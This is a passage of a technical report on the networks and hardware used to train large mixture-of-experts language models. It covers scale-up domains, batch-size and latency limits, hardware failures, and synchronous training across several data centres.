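An NVL72 rack uses copper cables, which are cheap and need little power. But at current signalling speeds, copper carries a signal only about a metre, so the whole domain has to fit in one or two racks. Bernadskiy and colleagues note that conventional optical modules would have used 20 kilowatts of an NVL72 rack's 120-kilowatt power budget. NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the same number of GPUs but doubles the speed of their links to 1,800 GB/s in each direction.

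Huawei accepted the extra power use of optical modules to join 384 chips in its CloudMatrix system. The links carry a little over a petabit per second in total, or about 330 GB/s per chip, which is just over a third of what each chip gets in an NVL72 rack.

Google arranges its TPUs in a *torus*, a grid in which each chip connects directly only to its neighbours and the edges wrap around. Pods of Ironwood, the generation it introduced in 2025, hold up to 9,216 chips. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a torus suits all-reduces because chips can pass partial sums around rings of neighbours without expensive switches. It suits all-to-alls less well because, in a two-dimensional torus, doubling the length of each side quadruples the chips but only doubles the links across the middle, so each chip gets half as much bandwidth to the far side. In its TPU v4 pods, Google used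 optical switches to rewire the grid before each job. One of the possible layouts, a twisted torus, has up to twice the bandwidth across the middle. Google has trained MoE versions of Gemini on TPUs despite this limitation.

Fast networks are also expensive. Feng and colleagues compared the price of an NVL72 rack (about $3 million) with the price of its processor modules bought separately ($2.16 million) and attributed the difference to the scale-up network. They estimated that a full-speed scale-out network would add 22% to the price of the rack. On these figures, the two networks account for about 40% of the combined cost.

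### Matching traffic to tiers

For MoE training, NVIDIA recommends splitting the model among as few GPUs as its memory needs allow and using the rest for data parallelism. It advises keeping tensor and expert parallelism inside a scale-up domain. If the model needs more GPUs than one domain holds, NVIDIA recommends adding pipeline stages instead of spreading each set of experts over several domains. It considers context parallelism worthwhile for sequences of 8,192 tokens or more.

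One of NVIDIA's own benchmarks illustrates the reasons. The August 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300 GPUs at 6,288 tokens per second per GPU. The engineers used two pipeline stages and divided each stage's experts among 32 GPUs, so a full set of experts takes 64 GPUs and fits in one rack. Each step covers 16.8 million tokens and lasts 10.4 seconds. Applying the earlier formulas gives these approximate loads:

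| Exchange | Sent per GPU per step | Average rate | Fastest tier available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to and from experts | 1.3 TB | 126 GB/s | Inside the rack (900 GB/s) |
| Activations between pipeline stages | 30 GB | 3 GB/s | Inside the rack (900 GB/s) |
| Gradients between copies | 64 GB | 6 GB/s | Between racks (100 GB/s) |

The expert traffic would take up 14% of each GPU's network capacity inside the rack, but would exceed its capacity on the slower link between racks. The gradients need only about 6% of that slower link. They include gradients for the experts, of which this run has four copies, and for the attention blocks and other shared parts, of which it has 128.

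With so little traffic between racks, adding racks should hardly slow the GPUs already in use. NVIDIA found that each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed when a DeepSeek-V3 run grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

### NVL72 racks against H100 servers

The most direct evidence for the value of a large scale-up domain is NVIDIA's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with its experts divided among 64 GPUs. Before optimisation, all-to-all communication took about 20% of training time inside an NVL72 rack of GB200s and 40% to 60% across eight H100 servers.

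The model and the number of GPUs sharing the experts were the same, but the chips were a generation apart. A GB200 GPU has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, more than twice the memory, and links to its neighbours that are twice as fast. The faster links reduce the share of time lost to communication, but the faster arithmetic increases that share by shortening the computation.

NVIDIA also timed single dispatches on both systems with the standard all-to-all, which makes it possible to separate the speed of the links from the size of the domain:

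| GPUs sharing the experts | GB200 NVL72 | H100 servers | H100 time divided by GB200 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 ms | 1.27 ms | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.74 ms | 5.77 ms | 7.8 |
| 64 | 0.93 ms | 9.16 ms | 9.9 |

With eight GPUs, all the traffic stays on the fast links in both systems, so the ratio of 1.7 mostly reflects the newer links. With 64 GPUs, the ratio is almost six times as high, because most of the H100 traffic has to leave the server. The tenfold gap also agrees with the shares of training time. If an H100 spends equal time computing and communicating, and a GB200 computes 2.5 times as fast, then the GB200 must communicate ten times as fast for communication to take 20% of its time.

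Good software closes much of this gap. To overlap the H100s' data transfers with computation, NVIDIA's engineers needed extra memory for buffers, which they freed by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The GB200 system didn't need this overlap, and its main bottleneck became the CPUs, which couldn't launch operations fast enough. The tuned GB200s reached 1,048 trillion FLOPs per second each, compared with 368 trillion for the H100s. This 2.8-fold difference is only slightly larger than the difference in peak speed.

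### The same chips in racks and in servers

NVIDIA also sells its newer GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers, under the names B200 and B300. The April 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* covers both these servers and NVL72 racks, which allows a comparison within one chip generation. The table shows how many more tokens per second each GPU processed in an NVL72 rack than in an eight-GPU server.

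| Model | GB200 rack over B200 servers | GB300 rack over B300 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | −3% | +3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +22% | +28% |
| Qwen3-235B | – | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | +49% | +59% |

The smallest model ran on eight GPUs in every case, and the rack gave it almost no advantage. The advantage grew with model size.

For the larger models in the table, the engineers kept each set of experts inside one server, so slow all-to-alls between servers can't explain the difference. For DeepSeek-V3 they used 16 pipeline stages on the servers, compared with two or four in the racks, but by the bubble formula the longer pipeline would add only about five percentage points of idle time. The number of tokens reaching each expert may matter more, because GPUs multiply larger batches more efficiently. Each GPU in a group sends an average of 128 tokens to each expert at a time, so an expert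 receives about 1,000 tokens from a group of 8 GPUs and 8,000 from a group of 64.

The advantage also depends on the model's design. Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with about 120 billion parameters, uses LatentMoE to shorten the vectors it sends to its experts. The engineers spread its experts over 64 B200 GPUs in eight servers. With matching settings and 4-bit arithmetic, the GB200 rack was 21% faster than the servers. With 8-bit arithmetic it was only 6% faster, although in that test only the rack used two-way tensor parallelism.

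Differences in software can be larger than any of these. In PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training*, engineers from PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s. Replacing the standard all-to-all with DeepEP raised throughput from 651 to 859 tokens per second per GPU, and 8-bit arithmetic in the experts raised it to 918. NVIDIA's own software reached 2,815 on the same number of B200s. The two setups probably differed in other ways, and NVIDIA forced its router to spread tokens evenly. Even so, this threefold gap is much larger than the rack's 49% advantage.

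### Prometheus and other frontier sites

Meta is building Prometheus, one of the largest training sites, in New Albany, Ohio. In October 2026, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) described hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several interconnected buildings, and a plan for about one million. Some of the buildings are conventional data centres, some are designed for AI, and some are structures that Meta can put up quickly. Two years earlier, the site handled ordinary web traffic.

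The layout follows the same tiers:

- **Scale-up domain.** Meta uses a version of the GB200 NVL72 that spreads its 72 GPUs over two racks, with 36 in each.
- **Scale-out network.** Each GPU has two 400-gigabit network cards, which together can send 100 GB/s. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes one network design that spans whole buildings and another for the company's largest clusters.
- **Links between buildings.** A further layer of switches joins the buildings' networks. It typically has 1/4.5 of the capacity of the networks below it. If every GPU sent data to another building at once, each would therefore get about 22 GB/s.

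That speed is more than three times what the gradients in the DeepSeek-V3 example need, but less than a fifth of what the expert traffic needs. A training run could therefore span several buildings and exchange gradients between them, as long as each set of experts stayed inside its own domain.

Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of Prometheus, with more than 85% goodput in pre-training and interruptions about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. Lee and colleagues expect the full million GPUs to work "in lockstep".

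Power is one reason to use several buildings. Lockwood (2026) reports in *Meta's GB200 cluster* that Meta has disclosed an 83,000-GPU cluster that draws 150 megawatts across five buildings of 30 megawatts each. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU and some 17,000 GPUs per building. Even Kimi K3's training state would fill only 226 B200s, so memory alone wouldn't force a developer to use a second building. Developers fill whole campuses because they want to finish large runs quickly and have other work for the chips.

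Some recent runs have needed much less capacity than these sites provide. Lockwood reports in *MAI-1* that Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 at a single site on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, in domains of 64, with 90% goodput. At 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, the run would have needed about 15 megawatts, half the capacity of one of Meta's five buildings.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, runs Colossus 2, a site with a reported capacity of 1,246 megawatts. In December 2026, Elon Musk forecast that it would roughly double within about 30 days (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). A site's power supply doesn't show how many of its chips work on one model.

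### Would larger fast domains help?

If a domain of 72 GPUs trains MoE models faster than a domain of eight, a domain of thousands might be even faster. Two groups have simulated this, and both include companies developing the hardware.

Bernadskiy and colleagues work at Lightmatter, which makes optical links that sit directly underneath a processor. Domains beyond one or two racks need optics, but conventional optical modules use about 20 picojoules per bit, or 288 watts per GPU at 14.4 terabits per second. Lightmatter says its own links use 4.3 picojoules per bit, or about 62 watts. Using a hardware model rather than a training run, the company projects that its technology would increase scale-up capability eightfold and train an MoE model with more than a trillion parameters 2.7 times as fast as an electrical design.

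*Breaking Through the Network Wall* (Berdesinski, Montigny and colleagues, August 2026) simulates an MoE model with 20 trillion parameters, about 165 billion of them active. The model has 2,304 experts and sends each token to 16 of them. The team, from the company Turbalance and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, expects models of this size around 2028 or 2029. The simulated cluster has 2,304 GPUs of NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra generation, in 16 racks of 144.

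One network had fast links inside each rack and slower links between racks. The other joined all 2,304 GPUs directly through 72 switches, each with ten times as many ports as the best current switch chips. The team tested two ways of dividing the model:

| Division of the model | GPU utilisation, racks with slower links between them | GPU utilisation, single fast domain | Reduction in training time |
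|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per GPU, shared by all 2,304 GPUs | 64% | 88% | 27.5% |
| Experts shared by 64 GPUs, with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism | 56% | 67% | 17.3% |

In both cases, all-to-alls ran 4.5 times as fast in the single domain. Training time fell by much less because the GPUs spent most of that time computing. Even in the first case, which the team designed as a stress test, GPUs in the ordinary racks were busy 64% of the time.

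The second case probably overstates the benefit. The team let expert traffic cross between racks, although a group of 64 GPUs would fit in a rack of 144. Parallel Folding lets engineers keep such a group in one rack even when the attention blocks use tensor parallelism. If the simulated racks had used it, the expert traffic would have stayed on the fast links in both networks, so the single domain would have had less room to improve on the racks.

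### A trillion-parameter model on a shared supercomputer

The EUROPA consortium's tests of its 952-billion-parameter model on JUPITER show that developers can do without much of this hardware. Hundreds of projects share JUPITER, and it wasn't designed for training giant language models. Slides in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) list about 6,000 nodes with four GPUs each, so one replica of the model, at 384 GPUs, uses less than 2% of the machine.

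JUPITER's scale-up domain is a single node of four GPUs, which send data to one another at 150 GB/s. Between nodes, each GPU has about 25 GB/s of bandwidth, half as much as the H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and a quarter as much as a GB300.

Simpson describes how the engineers raised throughput from 90 tokens per second per GPU in the first attempts to about 1,300. They moved saved activations to the neighbouring CPUs, rearranged the optimiser so that it needed little communication, and freed about 14 GiB of memory per GPU by changing when the software prepared to gather weights. They also had to keep the GPUs computing during transfers between nodes.

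With 33 billion active parameters, 1,300 tokens per second works out at 256 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, or about 26% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The true utilisation is higher because this estimate omits the attention comparisons, which could nearly double the computation for passages of 65,536 tokens.

This compares well with runs on better networks. NVIDIA's tuned H100 system processed 1,412 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek-V3, which has slightly more active parameters. That system used chips of the same generation, but it had twice the bandwidth between servers and processed much shorter passages. Wojdyla's team at Open Athena reached 21.5% MFU in NVL72 racks with its 535-billion-parameter model, which finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). The team's newer GPUs still did more work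 per second than JUPITER's.

Domyn, the Italian company in the consortium, had a higher MFU with an earlier model. NVIDIA's *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries* reports 40% MFU for that 355-billion-parameter model on more than 3,000 H100s in NVIDIA's cloud.

The JUPITER result gives the speed of one replica, and a full training run would need several. At 1,300 tokens per second per GPU, its 384 GPUs would take almost a year to process 15 trillion tokens. Ten replicas could do it in about five weeks if the gradient exchange didn't slow them down. It could also be hard to reserve thousands of GPUs for that long on a machine shared with other projects. Domyn is expanding its own supercomputer, Colosseum, in southern Italy with about $1.1 billion raised in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round,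 mostly in debt*).

JUPITER lacks large scale-up domains, but each of its GPUs can still send data between nodes 400 times as fast as an ordinary 500-megabit internet connection. The delay is microseconds instead of milliseconds.

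## Batch size, latency and hardware failures

In synchronous training, adding chips can only partly make up for slow links. Each chip has less to do and so more time to exchange data, but none can start a step until all have finished the previous one. A run with a deadline therefore has limited time for each step. Larger batches allow fewer, longer steps, but only up to a point.

### The critical batch size

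The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible training text. Small batches give noisy estimates, and doubling the batch halves the variance of the noise. While batches are small, doubling them lets the model reach the same loss in about half as many steps, with the same total number of tokens. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more tokens to the batch hardly changes it.

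Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this trade-off with a formula from 2018, which can be written in two parts:

tokens needed = D₀ × (1 + B/B₀)

steps needed = S₀ × (1 + B₀/B)

Here B is the batch size, and D₀ and S₀ are the smallest numbers of tokens and steps needed to reach a given loss. The *critical batch size*, B₀, equals D₀ divided by S₀.

| Batch size relative to B₀ | Tokens needed, relative to D₀ | Steps needed, relative to S₀ |
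|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of B₀ to B₀ cuts the number of steps by 82% but uses 82% more tokens. Another tenfold increase cuts the steps by only 45% and uses 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team, from the chip company Cerebras, trained about 400 dense models with up to 3.3 billion parameters and compared how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same loss. The critical batch size depended on the amount of training text and not on the size of the model. In tokens, the fitted law is roughly

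B₀ ≈ 96 × D₀^0.462

so a run with 100 times as much text can use batches about eight times as large. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the law gives about 117 million tokens, nearly twice the 63 million in DeepSeek's largest batches. This is a long extrapolation, because none of the test runs used more than about 550 billion tokens.

Two other results support the law. *How does critical batch size scale in pre-training?* (Zhang et al., 2024) used a different method and found an exponent of 0.47. In an older experiment with the language model BERT, doubling the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens gave no speed-up. The law predicts a critical size of about 12 million tokens for that run.

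Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, predicts the loss with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. A larger batch shrinks only its own term, so even an unlimited batch can't make up for too few steps. Schaipp also compares formulas for the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens, the formulas give values from 7 to 99 million, so the best batch size for a large run remains quite uncertain.

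### How long a step can last

The batch size and the number of training tokens determine how much time each step can take:

number of steps = training tokens / batch size

time per step = length of the run / number of steps

The table applies these formulas to a 100-day run at the critical batch size. For simplicity, it uses the total number of training tokens as D₀.

| Training tokens | Critical batch size | Steps | Time per step |
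|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion | 117 million | 126,000 | 68 seconds |
| 100 trillion | 283 million | 353,000 | 24 seconds |
| 2,000 trillion | 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which used it to plan a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across many sites. Steps get shorter as runs grow because the critical batch size grows only roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

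Within each step, data also has to pass through every layer in sequence, forwards and then backwards. If chips exchange data after each of two matrix multiplications per layer, the delays add up to

minimum time per step = 4 × number of layers × delay per exchange

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* uses a delay of 9 microseconds and a model with 120 layers, which gives a minimum total delay of about 4 milliseconds per training step. That is negligible in a step lasting several seconds. But with the 50-millisecond delay between continents, the minimum would be 24 seconds, longer than DeepSeek-V3's steps of about 19 seconds. More bandwidth wouldn't help, because the delay is the same however little data the chips send.

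Data parallelism is much less sensitive to delay than splitting a layer across chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two network delays per step, one for each half of the all-reduce, which total about 0.1 seconds between continents. Replicas can therefore be far apart if the link between them has enough bandwidth for their gradients, but chips that share a layer have to be close together.

### The 2024 estimate of the largest possible run

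In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run could get if it had to finish within three months. They modelled a transformer as a stack of feed-forward blocks and used a program to search for the fastest combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. They assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for dense models, and a batch size that grows with the cube root of the parameter count.

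Under these assumptions, a run with ten times the compute needs about ten times as many chips to finish on time, but each step contains only 4.6 times as much work. Each chip's share of a step falls by more than half, and so does the time to complete it. Eventually the chips work on such small pieces of each matrix that moving data takes longer than computing.

For dense models on H100s, they put this point at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, or a model with roughly 15 trillion parameters. Larger runs would still be possible, but each GPU would run at less than 80% of the speed it can sustain alone. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limit in about three years. It later estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, a fortieth of the limit.

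The second limit comes from latency. Combining the formulas for the time available and the minimum time per step gives

largest number of parameters = (length of the run × batch size) / (80 × number of layers × delay per exchange)

The limit for a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds is about 400 trillion parameters and 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs. A larger run couldn't finish on time with any number of chips.

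Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated other hardware:

| Hardware | Efficiency limit, dense models (FLOPs) | Efficiency limit, MoE models (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, every link as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

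The newer H100 has lower limits than the A100 because its arithmetic speed increased more than its memory and network speeds. NVL72 racks connect more GPUs through fast links, which should raise the limits, but their faster GPUs also need more data per second, so the gain is hard to predict without rerunning the simulation.

### Larger batches since 2024

The estimates depend heavily on batch size. When Epoch AI replaced its cautious assumption with the scaling that Zhang and colleagues measured, the efficiency limit for dense models rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, 150 times the original figure. Bergsma and colleagues found almost the same exponent in 2025 across a wider range of models, which makes the higher estimate more credible.

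Developers have also used batches much larger than 4 million tokens. In the latency formula, the maximum number of parameters is proportional to the batch size, and the maximum compute is proportional to the square of the batch size. With DeepSeek's 63 million tokens per batch and everything else unchanged, the latency limit on compute would be about 250 times as high.

Newer optimisers may allow even larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, compared it with Muon and SOAP, which, like Muon, takes account of the matrix structure of the weights. The NVIDIA team used Muon and batches of 50 million tokens to train a 72-billion-parameter MoE model on a trillion tokens. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained with AdamW and batches half as large. Bergsma's law predicts a critical batch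 size of only about 34 million tokens for a run of that length.

In other tests, Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. The 72-billion-parameter comparison isn't fully controlled, because the team increased the batch size gradually only in the run with larger batches.

### How sparsity affects the limit

In a simplified version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the largest efficient run is proportional to

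(batch size / number of layers)² / sparsity ratio

A sparser model therefore permits a run with more compute only if its batch size can grow faster than the square root of its sparsity ratio. The same calculation gives a maximum number of total parameters that doesn't depend on sparsity. An MoE model could be as large as the largest efficient dense model but would take fewer FLOPs to train.

The formula assumes that developers use 20 training tokens per total parameter, even for MoE models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph weren't sure this was right, but it agrees well with later practice. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 22 tokens per total parameter and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 20.

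Sparsity seems to increase the best batch size only slightly. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, 2026) carried out 1,800 training runs at Ant Group to find the optimal batch size at different sparsity levels. By their formula, a model that uses one in 32 of its experts should have batches 1.34 times as large as those of a dense model trained on the same number of tokens. The batch size would have to increase more than 5.7-fold to permit a larger run.

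This evidence concerns the optimal batch size, and the critical batch size could respond more strongly. The models used to fit the formula also had at most 6 billion parameters. Even so, for DeepSeek-V3's sparsity and number of training tokens, the formula gives a batch size of 58 million tokens, close to the 63 million DeepSeek used.

Khona and colleagues suggest why sparsity has so little effect. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert receives about 3% of the batch, or 1.9 million tokens out of 60 million. The experts could therefore be trained with much larger batches. But the attention blocks and other shared parts process every token, so they reach their critical batch size much sooner.

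A cluster can also limit how sparse a model should be. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, distinguish a cluster's theoretical compute from what it can deliver:

deliverable compute = peak compute × MFU × goodput

With a fixed number of FLOPs, their fitted law predicted lower loss for every increase in sparsity, up to a ratio of about 67, the highest they considered. They then fixed the hardware and training time instead, at four B200 servers for five days. Very sparse models used the GPUs less efficiently, so they could train on fewer tokens in that time. The best design was less sparse than the maximum and had a predicted loss 0.031 lower.

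### Failures in a synchronous run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that chips never fail. In a real synchronous run, one failed chip can stop all the others, because its replica can't finish the step and the other replicas need that replica's gradient. Operators usually replace the faulty server, reload the last saved copy of the training state (a *checkpoint*) and repeat any steps since then. A slow server also delays the run, because the rest have to wait for it.

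If interruptions stay as rare per GPU as in Meta's Muse Wonder runs, where Lee and colleagues counted one every 47,000 GPU-hours, larger runs stop more often:

| GPUs in the run | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 384 (one replica of the EUROPA model) | 5 days |
| 16,384 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 2.9 hours |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes |

The share of time lost is roughly the time lost per interruption divided by the time between interruptions. With 100,000 GPUs, each minute lost per interruption wastes about 3.5% of the run. To match Meta's goodput of 85%, a developer could lose at most about four minutes per interruption, including time spent repeating steps. Each four-minute stop would waste nearly 7,000 GPU-hours.

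Doubling the number of GPUs doubles the share of time lost and quadruples the GPU-hours wasted per day. If the million GPUs planned for Prometheus all trained one model at the same interruption rate, recovery would have to take at most 25 seconds to keep goodput at 85%. Meta has since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, partly through firmware fixes, but recovery could still take only about 29 seconds.

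A run on that scale would therefore need much more reliable hardware, almost immediate recovery, or a way for the remaining chips to keep training when some fail. Dividing the chips into groups that can train independently for a while would confine most failures to one group, but the groups would no longer combine their gradients at every step.

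## Training one model across several linked data centres

The most serious objection to the argument for centralisation is that synchronous training can span several data centres. Developers can put one or more complete replicas of the model in each data centre, keep tensor and expert traffic on the local networks, and send only gradients between sites, once per step. Each replica still needs a large group of closely connected chips, but the replicas can be hundreds of kilometres apart if the link between them delivers the gradients in time.

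### The bandwidth that gradients need

Replicas at the same site can combine their gradients before sending anything to another site. NVIDIA describes this method, a *hierarchical all-reduce*, in three steps:

1. Within each site, a reduce-scatter adds up the local replicas' gradients and leaves each chip with the totals for one piece.
2. Chips that hold the same piece at different sites exchange their totals and add them together.
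3. Within each site, an all-gather passes the finished pieces around.

With two sites, each one sends the other a single complete gradient, however many replicas it holds. The gradient has one number for every parameter, so at 16 bits per number

bits sent each way per step = 16 × total parameters

If the exchange overlaps completely with computation, it can take as long as the step itself:

time per step = 6 × active parameters × batch size / cluster speed

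The cluster speed is the number of FLOPs per second that the chips at both sites achieve together. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

bandwidth each way = 8/3 × sparsity ratio × cluster speed / batch size

The bandwidth needed between data centres to train a dense model doesn't depend on its number of parameters, because doubling the model's size doubles both the gradient to be sent and the time each training step takes. An MoE model needs more bandwidth because it has to exchange gradients for all its experts, while each token uses only a few of them. This multiplies the required bandwidth by the sparsity ratio (total parameters divided by active parameters).

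The table applies this to 16,384 H100s split evenly between two sites. Each GPU runs at 400 trillion FLOPs per second, the average for Meta's GPUs when training Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Sparsity ratio | Tokens per batch | Time per step | Gradient | Bandwidth each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 16.8 million | 6.2 s | 0.8 TB | 1.0 Tb/s |
| Shaped like DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 63 million | 2.1 s | 1.3 TB | 5.0 Tb/s |

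The MoE model needs five times as much bandwidth, rather than 18 times, because its batches are almost four times as large. Neither model needs much bandwidth by the standards of optical fibre. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a single pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction. The MoE model would use a tenth of that capacity.

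In practice the link would need some spare capacity, because the chips produce gradients only during the backward pass and finish the last ones at the end of the step. If the exchange did not overlap with computation at all, engineers would need 20 times the bandwidth to keep it from adding more than 5% to each step, or 20 Tb/s for Llama and 100 Tb/s for the MoE model. Two pairs of fibres could carry even the larger amount. Exchanging gradients as 4-byte numbers, as Meta did for Llama, would double all these figures.

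The bandwidth requirement also grows with the number of chips, because a faster cluster finishes each step sooner. Larger batches offset this, up to the critical batch size.

### Splitting the experts instead

Dividing the experts of a single replica between two sites would take far more bandwidth than keeping complete replicas at each site. Suppose 100,000 chips, half at each site, train a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3 at DeepSeek's pace of about 1,400 tokens per second per chip. Each token generates about 20 MB of expert traffic, and half of it would have to cross between the sites. The link would need about 6,000 Tb/s in each direction, or about 1,400 Tb/s if only one copy of each token crossed. With complete replicas at each site, the same chips would need only about 24 Tb/s for gradients.

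Meta's links between regions are supposed to carry 16 to 48 petabits per second, so bandwidth alone doesn't rule out training one model across several data centres. Delay is another obstacle. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre, so over that distance DeepSeek-V3's 232 all-to-alls would keep the chips waiting for about 1.2 seconds per micro-batch, unless the chips had other micro-batches to work on.

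### Runs that have spanned several sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across more than one data centre, using large groups of directly connected TPUs called "superpods". According to *Gemini* (2023), Google divided the model among the chips inside each superpod and used synchronous data parallelism between superpods. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs each. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour.

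Spreading out the chips didn't prevent high goodput. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Meta reported more than 85% for its Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, and Microsoft reported 90% for MAI-Base-1 at a single site. The companies may count lost time differently. Google hasn't said how far apart its data centres were. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 used between 2 and 20 pods in two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on one campus.

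OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. He didn't say in the quoted remarks where the clusters were, so they could have been close together.

Meta pre-trained Llama 4, a family of MoE models, on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Tensor, context and expert parallelism stayed inside one zone of a building. Pipeline traffic could cross between zones, but only data-parallel traffic, which made up 11.3% of the total, crossed between buildings.

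The links between Meta's buildings had between a third and an eighth of the capacity of the networks they joined. Messages also took longer to travel between buildings, with 99% arriving within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside one building. Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation despite this but don't give a figure. Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that a developer can train a large MoE model across buildings in the same area, but it doesn't show whether the same layout works over hundreds of kilometres.

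NVIDIA tested a longer distance with Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number of GPUs with half of them in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept more than 96% of the original throughput, and MFU fell from 51% to 49%.

A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light would need in a direct fibre, so the cable probably followed a longer route. The engineers used the hierarchical all-reduce and split the exchange into chunks that the chips could send while computing. Each site also kept its own complete optimiser state, so both could make the same update from the combined gradient without sending each other the new weights.

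The comparison is useful because the number of GPUs stayed the same, but it leaves some uncertainty. NVIDIA sells the hardware and develops the software, and it doesn't disclose the link's capacity or the batch size, so outsiders can't tell how much spare bandwidth there was. A dense model is also an easier case than a mixture-of-experts model. With the same batch size and computing speed, a model with DeepSeek-V3's sparsity ratio would need 18 times as much bandwidth for its gradients.

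### Whole replicas or pipeline stages

Developers can also split one replica between two sites by putting the first half of its layers at one and the second half at the other. Each token's vector then crosses the link once in the forward pass, and a gradient of the same length returns in the backward pass. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, each site would send about 0.9 TB per step, compared with 1.3 TB if each held a complete replica and they exchanged gradients. For Llama 3.1 405B, each site would send 0.55 TB instead of 0.8 TB.

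Interleaving removes this advantage. Meta gave each Llama chip about eight separate groups of layers. If that pipeline were split across sites, every token would pass back and forth between them many times, and each site would send roughly 8 TB per step, ten times as much as with complete replicas. But adding experts to a model enlarges its gradient without lengthening the vectors that pass between pipeline stages, so a pipeline may suit a very sparse model better.

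Li and colleagues at Meta and Harvard measured the trade-off on clusters of H100s with adjustable links between them. When these links had one sixteenth of full capacity, complete replicas trained a dense model with 17 billion parameters 28% faster than a pipeline split. But for an MoE model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, the pipeline split was 49% faster.

The MoE test used batches of about half a million tokens, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek's 63 million. Larger batches would increase pipeline traffic but leave the gradients the same size, so complete replicas should do better in a full-scale run. In a simulation with about 8,000 GPUs in two buildings, the pipeline also did better for models with many experts when bandwidth was scarce. But in simulations of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs, pipeline splits did no better than replicas and were up to 6.6% slower.

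Training speed also depends on how the GPUs exchange data. Meta's standard method is fully sharded, so both weights and gradients travel between buildings. Li and colleagues also tried a hierarchical version, where each group of GPUs kept a complete set of weights and sent only gradients to the other group. This made the dense model train 6.8% faster with the slowest links. It was slightly slower with faster links, because it used memory that could have gone to larger micro-batches.

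None of these layouts splits a layer's experts across sites, so developers still need a fast local network for each replica, or at least for each pipeline stage. They do have some choice about what to send over the slower links between sites.

### Networks for distant sites

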